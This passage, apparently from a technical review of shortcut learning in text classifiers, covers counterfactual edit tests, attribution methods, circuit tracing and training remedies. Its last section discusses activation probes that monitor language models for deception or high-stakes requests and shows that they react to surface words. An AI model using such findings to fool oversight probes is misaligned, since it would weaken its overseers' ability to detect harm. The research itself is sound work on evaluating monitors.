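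Part of that gap may exist because documents that go against the cue are harder for any model, so a model trained on balanced data is a useful comparison. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes one alongside language models fine-tuned with shortcuts of several strengths. In Baillargeon and Lamontagne's study of length, the model trained on unaltered reviews served as the comparison.

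The best-known early case is Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). In their task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77 per cent accuracy, three points below people untrained in the task.

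BERT's best run still reached 71 per cent accuracy when it was given only the two warrants, without the argument. The strongest single-word cue was "not". Across the whole dataset, when only one of the two warrants contained "not", that warrant was correct 61 per cent of the time.

Niven and Kao then built a test set containing every example twice, the second time with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, the correct warrant changes when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. A model that doesn't use the claim picks the same warrant both times and is right once, so it scores 50 per cent. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50.4 per cent, and its best run reached 53.3 per cent.

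This balanced every cue in the warrants, including the word "not". That word alone cannot explain BERT's score, because choosing the warrant with "not" was right only 52 per cent of the time in the original test set. The result therefore shows that BERT's success depended on something other than the link between claim and warrant, but it does not identify a particular word. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Stronger cues could have hidden a weak grasp of the arguments, but the scores make this unlikely. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns a 2018 model trained on 1,210 examples.

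### Counterfactual edits

To test a particular cue, the auditor can remove it from a document without changing the correct label, then run the model again. Each document is compared with its own edited version, so differences in topic or difficulty between documents don't affect the comparison.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process, from finding cues to editing them out, in a system called UNMASK. On MNLI, it works as follows:

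1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. Merging duplicates and repairing or discarding faulty rules reduced 625 candidates to 172.
2. A statistical filter tests each pattern's link with each label, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and has to pass again on held-out pairs. The ten best survivors go forward.
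3. A screening step compares predictions on real examples, much like the error-rate test for "refund". It checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of pairs that have the associated label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, judges the new pair's label without being told what it should be. GPT-4o tries again if either check fails.

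A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. The changes reported for the ten patterns appear to be BERT's, averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
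| Shared words are over half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | used | used |
| Shared words are over 40% of all different words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | used | used |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
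| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not detected |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not detected |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | used | not detected |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not detected | not detected |

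All ten patterns had passed the screening for both models, so the error-rate comparison alone would have classified them all as used. But the ten patterns represent fewer than ten separate cues, because three measure word overlap and most of the six for contradiction match much the same negative words.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the pattern with an odds ratio of 10 as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue that is strongly linked to the label in the data. The evidence is weak because the pattern is rare and only 27 edited pairs were available. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that BERT is said to use. They put the power of the test (its chance of detecting an effect of this size) at 0.34. That figure fits a significance level of 0.05, but they applied a level of 0.01, which reduces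 the power to about 0.15. Raising the power to 0.8 at that level would take about 120 pairs. BERT may well use this pattern even though the test didn't detect it.

Some of the findings that the model uses a cue are uncertain too, because an edit can change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that, on a strict reading, the original label no longer fit five of them, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect model's probability for contradiction will fall by up to 10 points on average. Several of the measured effects are smaller than 10 points.

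Both models received the same edits, so each can serve as a check on the other. Removing "no" and "none" from hypotheses whose premise contained "there" or a form of "be" lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points but hardly changed RoBERTa's. If the edits had damaged the labels, that would probably have affected both models, so BERT seems to have used this pattern. The comparison doesn't help with the six patterns whose removal affected both models.

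An edit also changes more than its target, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. To remove word overlap, GPT-4o has to rephrase one of the sentences, and a paraphrase may be harder to match with the original, which could explain some of the 15-point fall. Joshi and colleagues had already found that a model needs overlap for the task, so removing it should affect even a good model to some extent.

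When one edit removes several patterns, their effects on the prediction cannot be separated. One hypothesis in the dataset denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". A single edit to this pair removed four of the ten patterns, and any change in the prediction would count towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes.

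The same example shows how an edit can remove too little. In the new hypothesis, the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. The negation rule matches a fixed list of words that includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code recorded the negation as removed. A model that relied on negation in general could keep its old answer, and the test would then understate its reliance.

Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained BERT to discount what could be predicted from the patterns alone. Accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, while accuracy on MNLI barely changed. This is evidence that BERT had relied on overlap, since a model that ignored overlap should have gained little.

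### Identity terms and insults in CivilComments

In CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and acceptable comments, the system again selected ten patterns. Six contain identity terms, such as words for religions, races and sexual orientations. Together these six cover all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight groups the dataset's annotators had marked, although the system never saw those annotations. The other patterns include insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

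BERT and RoBERTa used all ten patterns, according to the edit test. For BERT, removing religious terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49, and removing insults lowered it by 67. But these edits removed every pattern found in a comment, so the figure for religious terms may include the effect of an insult in the same comment. In a stricter version of the test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still used every pattern except interjections.

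Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced for those nine patterns raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity group and label from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1 per cent with groups labelled by hand. The identity terms therefore seem to have caused some of the errors. The result for insults is harder to interpret, because a moderation model should react to them.

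### Length and format in RewardBench2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of better and worse chatbot answers for testing reward models. In its "Focus" subset, answers of more than 300 words were more often the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.4, and so were answers with more than three bullet points. Section headings were more common in the better answers in the subset on factual accuracy. Apologies were more common in the better answers in the safety subset, with an odds ratio of 25.5, though declining a harmful request is often the right answer.

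Ravuru and Srivastava describe these as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model, so the results describe only the benchmark. The link with length also runs opposite to the usual concern that reward models favour long answers. A model that favoured them would lose points on "Focus".

### Whether an edit can test a sentiment word

The results are least convincing for film reviews. The filter selected ten patterns in each of two collections, IMDb and SST-2 (short excerpts from reviews). Most were lists of words such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible" or "superb" and "excellent". Eight patterns in IMDb and five in SST-2 had enough examples to test. BERT used none of them by the edit test, and the average changes were only 0.67 points for IMDb and 0.26 for SST-2.

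Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, since sentiment words are part of the task and should not count as shortcuts. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these words. The two explanations conflict, and the test supports neither, because every edit has to preserve the sentiment. An editor who removes "terrible" from a negative review must leave or add other words that are just as negative. A model that classifies reviews only by such words would have about as much evidence as before and give the same answer.

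The test can miss this completely. Suppose a model ignores word order and adds 1.5 to a review's negative score for each negative word. A review with six such words has a score of 9, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 99.99 per cent. If an edit removes one of these words without replacing it, the score falls to 7.5 and the probability to 99.94 per cent. The change is far below the 3-point threshold, even though the model relies only on sentiment words.

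The insults in CivilComments cast further doubt on the claim. They express toxicity just as "terrible" expresses a low opinion, yet removing them had the largest effect. This may be because a single insult can make a comment toxic, while a review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion.

As with "not", a better test keeps the word and changes the correct label. "I expected a terrible film and loved every minute" contains "terrible" but is positive. If a model classifies many such sentences as negative, it is relying on the word regardless of its context.

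Other low figures from edit tests need the same caution. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), which studies how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, removing shortcut features rarely changed the predictions of fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The clearest exception was a fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which changed its answer in 11 per cent of cases on one dataset. A low rate may mean that a model ignores the feature, or that the rest of the text contains enough evidence for the same answer.

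### What word-attribution methods add

An edit tests a cue that someone has already proposed. Word-attribution methods can be used without a proposed cue because they score every word in a document for its contribution to the prediction. However, different methods can give very different scores. In one film review, "eastwood" had the highest score by one method, the lowest by two others and a middling score by a fourth.

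In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in training data to find out which methods to trust. They added nonsense words to some of the texts and let these words determine the label. In the simplest version a single word decided the label, in another a word counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third the order of two words mattered. BERT models trained on these texts were right 99.9 per cent of the time on test texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained without the shortcut scored 50 per cent, so the first group must have been using the planted words.

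Bastings and colleagues then checked what share of each method's top-ranked words were the planted ones. They compared four main methods:

- **Gradient L2** measures how strongly the prediction reacts to tiny changes in the vector that represents a word. For BERT, its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests. The lowest was 0.87, on long reviews.
- **Gradient times input** multiplies those reactions by the word's vector. Its precision for BERT was between 0.29 and 0.59.
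- **Integrated gradients** averages the reactions along a path from a blank input to the real text. Its results varied greatly with what counted as blank.
- **LIME** hides random sets of words many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. With enough repetitions, it nearly always found single words but often missed one of a pair.

Gradient L2 worked best for BERT, but on the LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half of the planted words in most tests, while gradient times input found every single-word shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same experiments, recommends Gradient L2 for checking BERT classifiers that read one text at a time. Each result comes from a single training run. The planted words were also perfect predictors, so natural cues may be harder to find.

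Attribution scores also don't show how words interact. They may highlight two words without showing that their order matters. Because they are assigned only to words, they are a poor way to find cues such as length or the overlap between two sentences.

Attribution methods may fail to reveal a cue that the auditor doesn't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to new images. Attribution methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but often did so even for models that did not use it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

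Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people slightly more careful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with the kind of explanation that measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

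These findings may not carry over fully to text, where a strange highlighted word is easy to notice. But topic and a publisher's style, like the blur, are spread through the whole input, so highlights are unlikely to reveal them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. For now, it is safest to treat a highlighted word as a possible cue and test it by editing the text.

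### Tracing a cue inside the network

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal calculations to test whether it uses a cue, since a network may contain information that it never uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against assuming that information controls a model's output because it can be read from the model's internal state. For example, the experiments that recovered a sentence's length from BERT's token vectors show only that the vectors contained it.

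Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens traced a planted cue through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025). They inserted a "good" actor's name into some positive film reviews and a "bad" actor's name into some negative ones, then fine-tuned the model to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of the training set. On positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84 per cent with the original names to 54 per cent with the "bad" actor's name. On negative test reviews, it fell from 70 to 33 per cent with the "good" actor's name.

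To find the parts of the network responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching. It takes three runs:

1. They ran the model on a positive review containing the bad actor's name.
2. They replaced the name with a random one of the same length and stored the network's internal values.
3. They ran the original review again, but with one component's values replaced by the stored ones.

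If the third run moves the prediction away from "negative", that component was passing on the effect of the name. The largest effects came from three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. The most important head was in one of the last layers and attended more strongly to the planted name than to random names. The researchers traced the effect further back and found that an early layer had added information to the name. The heads then carried this information to the point where the model produces its answer.

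They checked this account in two ways. First, they gave the model reviews containing a random name but inserted the values that these components had produced for the bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the actor's name. The traced route therefore carried a little over half of the effect on positive reviews and about 69 per cent on negative ones, and the rest must have passed through other parts of the model.

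Second, they switched the heads off. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. But the improvement was uneven, and the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

Switching off a head leaves the text unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of rewriting a document. It also shows how the cue reaches the prediction, which no test on inputs and outputs can do. But Eshuijs and colleagues had planted the cue and knew exactly which name to replace. They studied one kind of cue in one small model, and they note that later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

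*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method that relies less on knowing the cue in advance. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers broke the classifier's computation into 67 internal features that a person could interpret, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. It worked about as well as choosing the features using balanced data, which an auditor often doesn't have.

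## Why one model uses a cue that another ignores

Two models trained on the same documents can learn different rules. In the edit tests on MNLI, BERT used more of the cues than RoBERTa did, and on ISOT, DistilBERT failed on new topics that a linear model classified fairly well. An audit of the training data cannot explain these differences. A model's use of a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label, how easily the model can extract it, how many training examples contradict it, what the model learned in pretraining and what its training objective rewards.

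### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the first two factors. A feature's **predictivity** is the probability that it points to the right label on its own. Its **availability** covers whatever makes a model use it more than its predictivity would justify. For the parcel company, a rule based on "refund" is right 85 per cent of the time. Suppose a rule based on how coherent the customer's story is would be right 90 per cent of the time. Coherence is more predictive, but "refund" is more available because the model only has to detect one word.

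Hermann and colleagues tested this trade-off on artificial data. Each example had two hidden numbers, a "core" feature that predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and a "shortcut" that was no more reliable than that. They multiplied each number by a scale factor and spread it over 100 inputs, so a larger factor made a feature more prominent but no more reliable. They then trained small networks on 3,200 examples and compared the networks' decisions at 900 test points with those of the best possible classifier.

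When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more prominent one. They also relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would when it was right only 85 per cent of the time but had 64 times the scale of the other feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in networks without nonlinear layers.

A mathematical analysis of a very wide two-layer network gives a simple rule for the trade-off. If *a* is a feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations, the network leans towards a more prominent shortcut when

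*a*(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > *a*(core) × μ(core).

A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The shortcut therefore needs only about 1.24 times the scale of the core feature. This figure is rough because the derivation relies on several approximations.

Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in image classifiers, which favoured larger objects and backgrounds, but they did not test text classifiers. A cue that recurs throughout a document, such as a publisher's style, may have a similar advantage over one that appears once. In a trained model, availability is also hard to measure separately from a cue's correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose when this correlation rose.

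### How many counterexamples a model needs

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied a similar trade-off in text by asking how many counterexamples a model needs before it stops using a cue. A counterexample here is a training text that contains the cue but not the feature that determines the label, such as a genuine complaint containing "refund".

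To measure how easily a model can extract a feature, the researchers trained it to detect that feature on growing amounts of data and added up its errors, expressed in bits. The total is small for a feature that the model learns quickly. They divided the cue's total by the intended feature's total, so a high ratio means that the intended feature is easy to extract relative to the cue.

They first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, using the presence of the number 2 as the cue. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the cue after training with only 200 counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took more than 1,000 times as many bits, the network kept using the cue even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

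Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 generated datasets. In one dataset, the cue was a negation word, which occurs in both the grammatical "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". In several others, the cue was sentence length. Each training set began with 2,000 examples in which the cue and correct grammar always occurred together, and the researchers added counterexamples at rates from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

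The easier the intended feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to reach near-perfect scores. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. With another measure of ease, the correlation was −0.64 for BERT and −0.81 for T5, so the general pattern is more reliable than the ranking of models.

In some datasets, the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, and the models learned the intended feature without counterexamples. An auditor would find a perfect cue in such a dataset, but the trained model would not depend on it. Ease of extraction also depends on the model, so one model can rely on a cue that another ignores. This might explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. However, Lovering and colleagues point out that they found a correlation and did not show that ease of extraction causes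 a model to use a feature.

### Planted words, styles and concepts

Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment with "honestly" in emotional texts was described earlier, also added the word to Yelp reviews. In the strongest version, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, half of the three-star ones, three quarters of the four-star ones and all of the five-star ones. To weaken the cue, they multiplied these proportions by 0.8 or 0.6. The table compares BERT's accuracy with what an audit of the training data would find, as calculated from this design.

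| Strength | Five-star share with the word | Five-star share without it | z for five stars | BERT, same pattern | BERT, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 0% | 34 | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 7% | 31 | 62.8% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 11% | 27 | 61.4% | 58.6% |

The class share is the same in all three versions and the z-statistic falls only slightly, but the gap between the two tests shrinks from 27 points to less than three. At full strength, every five-star review contains the word. At a strength of 0.8, about 380 of the 1,900 five-star training reviews lack it, so BERT can no longer use its absence to rule out a five-star rating. An auditor should therefore look at documents without a cue as well as those with it.

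The study covered seven kinds of cue in three datasets. These included single words, synonyms, the mention of a country or city, formal or casual language, and imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In beer reviews, where the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth, the cues were whether the review also discussed aroma or appearance, and whether its opinion of the aroma matched the rating. Zhou and colleagues compared BERT with three Llama models tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost when the cue was reversed.

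| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: single word | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp: synonyms | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Yelp: country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp: formality | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Yelp: author's style | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Emotions: single word | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions: synonyms | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
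| Emotions: country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emotions: formality | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Emotions: author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Beer: subject discussed | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models lost less than BERT in 33 of the 36 comparisons, but Llama 2 13B lost more than the smaller 7B version on every Yelp cue. Its loss of 56.2 points was not statistically significant, probably because its results varied a great deal between runs. The Llama models barely used countries and cities as cues but still relied heavily on style in the emotion dataset, which has only about 1,600 training texts.

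Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods for resisting shortcuts. A2R and CR are designed to select the parts of a text that justify the label, while AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples the model gets wrong. Macro F1 fell less for A2R than for BERT in nine of the twelve settings, for CR in eleven and for AFR in eight. A2R lost only 0.4 points on the country and city cue in Yelp, probably because it selects whole sentences and could drop the one that named the place. It did worse than BERT on the two style cues in Yelp, which affect every sentence. Some of the smaller losses reflect lower starting scores. In the emotion dataset with the single-word cue, CR scored 48.3 even when the cue held, compared with 83.4 for BERT.

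### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining can make both the intended feature and the cue easier to extract. The country and city test shows how it can help a model use a shortcut. None of the places in the test reviews had appeared in the training reviews, but BERT could still use their names, presumably because it had learned in pretraining which were countries and which were cities. A bag-of-words classifier could not have used names it had not seen in training.

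Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) suggest as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar kinds of data, but does not help when the training data are biased. The results of Lovering and colleagues indicate that it may still help with some biases, since a model should need fewer counterexamples if pretraining makes the intended feature easy enough to extract.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a more recent LessWrong post, describes an experiment that used full fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each training set, two features always went together. In one of them, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified the texts by whether they were in Spanish or English.

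The experiment covered 663 pairs of features drawn from a set of 37. A single strength score per feature, similar to a chess rating, predicted which feature the model would follow in 92.4 per cent of held-out pairs. The strongest included language and "leetspeak" (digits in place of letters), both of which run through the whole passage. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. The ranking was largely similar in a 27-billion-parameter model.

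These results support the idea that some features are more available than others in current language models too. However, no training example contradicted either feature, so the experiment doesn't show how many counterexamples a large model needs. When the prompt named the intended feature during fine-tuning, the model usually moved towards it. An encoder with a plain classification layer doesn't offer this remedy. The author thinks the overall story is about 80 per cent likely to be correct, but that at least one conclusion is probably wrong, partly because AI tools ran so many of the experiments.

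### The dispute over generative classifiers

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far are **discriminative**, meaning they learn to predict the label from the text, p(y | x). A **generative** classifier instead learns what the texts of each class look like, p(x | y). To build one, the developer puts a class marker at the start of each training document and trains a language model to predict the tokens that follow. To classify a new document, the developer runs the model once with each marker and chooses the class whose marker makes the document most probable.

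Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that modeling the whole text protects a generative classifier against shortcuts. Once a discriminative model can classify most training examples with a cue, its errors on them are tiny and it learns little more from them. A generative model has to predict every token, so it keeps learning about the rest of the text. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in the Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative*, argue the opposite. A generative model has to learn every regularity of a class, including the cue, so a document without the cue will look improbable for its true class.

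Both groups tested models on CivilComments, the only text dataset among Li and colleagues' five main benchmarks. The table gives overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity group and label. All the models were trained from scratch, and those from Kasa and colleagues have about 30 million parameters.

| Model | Li and colleagues: overall / worst group | Kasa and colleagues: overall / worst group |
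|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6 / 53.3 | 91.7 / 43.3 |
| Discriminative, same network as the generative model | 91.4 / 35.7 | not tested |
| Language model that predicts the label after the text | 91.7 / 35.4 | 91.6 / 52.9 |
| Generative, label before the text | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.7 / 27.1 |

The last two rows contradict each other, although the designs are nearly the same. Kasa and colleagues say that earlier work often confused the training objective with the network's architecture, but Li and colleagues controlled for architecture in this comparison. The Amazon study did not control for architecture when it compared BERT with the generative GPT-2.

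Some models flag comments as toxic more readily than others, which may explain part of the conflict. A model that labels every comment acceptable would be right 88.6 per cent of the time and have a worst-group accuracy of zero. The smallest generative model in the Amazon study has exactly these scores, so its zero reflects a failure to learn the task and is not evidence of a shortcut. The generative model from Li and colleagues is less accurate overall than a model that labels every comment acceptable, so it must flag many acceptable comments. Flagging more comments can raise worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

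The two groups also chose their final models differently, Li and colleagues by class-balanced accuracy and Kasa and colleagues by weighted F1, which gives more weight to the common class. Kasa and colleagues ran each text model only once. However, Li and colleagues report that, across many training runs, generative models had better worst-group accuracy at a given overall accuracy, so the flagging threshold may not be the whole explanation. A more direct test would compare AUC within each identity group, over several runs and with the same selection rule.

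In their other text experiment, Kasa and colleagues used film reviews rewritten in Shakespearean or "Gen Z" English. When style matched sentiment in 90 per cent of the training reviews, the worst-group accuracy of the generative GPT-2 fell to nearly zero, compared with about 27 per cent for BERT. But the reported overall accuracy of about 90 per cent is inconsistent with the test they describe. They say they assigned styles at random, which should give four groups of similar size, so a model that gets nearly every review in one group wrong could be right at most about 75 per cent of the time.

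Experiments on artificial data also give conflicting results. Li and colleagues compared two classical linear methods and found that the generative one did better with more irrelevant noise. Kasa and colleagues compared two small neural networks of nearly equal size, and the generative one's performance fell almost to chance as they added noise inputs. They argue that the linear generative method had an unfair advantage because its assumptions matched the data. Even Li and colleagues found that this method lost its advantage when the intended feature became less consistent. For text, there is so far no good reason to assume that a generative classifier will avoid a shortcut.

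### Training on cues that stay reliable

The training objective can also penalise cues whose reliability varies. Invariant risk minimization divides the training data into two or more groups, called environments, and penalises a model if adjusting its output differently for each group would improve its predictions. Suppose "refund" indicates the right class in 90 per cent of the parcel company's complaints from one year and 70 per cent from the next. A model that relies on the word will be underconfident in the first year and overconfident in the second, so the penalty pushes it towards evidence that is equally reliable in both.

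Grunenwald and colleagues compared invariant training with standard training on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They tested each dataset with a label-generated cue, a confounded cue and a cue created by selection, for nine comparisons in total. Invariant training was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate when the cue was reversed in the test data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when the cue still held. The largest gain was for film descriptions with a label-generated cue, where accuracy rose from 14.7 to 72.8 per cent.

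They also used real biographies in which gender was correlated with profession. Across ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy when the correlation was reversed was 43.4 per cent after standard training and 78.8 per cent after invariant training. Standard training did worst on professions with similar biographies, averaging 28.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent on professions with very different biographies. This fits the idea that a model relies more on a cue when the intended distinction is hard to extract.

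A stronger penalty in invariant training can make a model rely less on a cue but also make it less accurate on unedited text. In film reviews with actors' names planted in them, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points after standard training, 14.6 after invariant training with a mild penalty and 4.9 with a strong one. But the strong penalty also reduced accuracy on unedited reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent.

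The method also needs environments in which the cue's reliability differs. Splitting ISOT by date would not help, because "Reuters" would mark genuine articles equally well in every period. Earlier researchers found little benefit when they used MNLI's natural genres as environments.

As in their experiments on length, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. The comparison is fair because both methods worked from the same features. However, the results do not show what would happen with full fine-tuning. If all the weights can change, a network may satisfy the penalty in training and still use the cue on new data.

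## Audits of detectors applied to AI systems

Researchers also train classifiers to monitor language models. These detectors sort a model's inputs, outputs or internal states into classes, such as deceptive and honest replies, dangerous and ordinary requests, or texts that were and were not in the model's training data. Real examples of one class are often scarce, so researchers ask a language model to write them, or collect the two classes from different places. The classes can then differ in wording for reasons unrelated to the property of interest, as they do in many fake-news collections.

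### Activation probes and word baselines

An **activation probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. Most probes are linear, like a logistic regression on word counts. Probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations.

The natural baseline for a probe is a classifier of the same kind trained only on the words in the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained one logistic regression on several thousand activations per prompt and another on TF-IDF values for the same prompts, using the same labels and split. The comparison is fair because a model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can encode which words the text contains. If the TF-IDF classifier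 predicts the label just as well, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything more than vocabulary.

The baseline learns about each word separately, whereas a probe benefits from the model's pretraining and may treat "blaze" like "fire" even if only one of them was in its training set. Part of a probe's lead over the baseline may therefore come from how it handles related words. A baseline built on sentence embeddings from another pretrained model can help check this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes such a baseline in a test of probes that predict what capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes were right about the aspect the cue targeted 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for both the embedding baseline and a classifier that used short word sequences. The handling of synonyms is therefore unlikely to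 explain the gap in that case.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training texts. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations first, then messages about them in four languages and various tones, lengths and styles. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove messages dominated by revealing words. That classifier labelled 88.9 per cent of the training data correctly. Its best signs of high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and its best signs of low stakes included "minor" and "whiskers".

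The probe, which used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUC above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on six collections from other sources, including medical reports and social media posts about mental health. A TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word frequencies, was trained on the same synthetic messages and did far worse on these collections.

Despite this result, the six collections may still contain word cues. Their vocabulary differs greatly from that of the synthetic messages, so a word that reveals the stakes in a medical report may not occur in the training data. Four of the collections have a development set, so an auditor could train a word classifier on each development set and test it on the matching test set.

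The probe still reacted to single words. It classified a harmless message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its classification when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered its scores in serious situations. Both "emergency" and "minor" were on the list of revealing words from the training data. These hand-picked examples don't show how often a single word decides the prediction.

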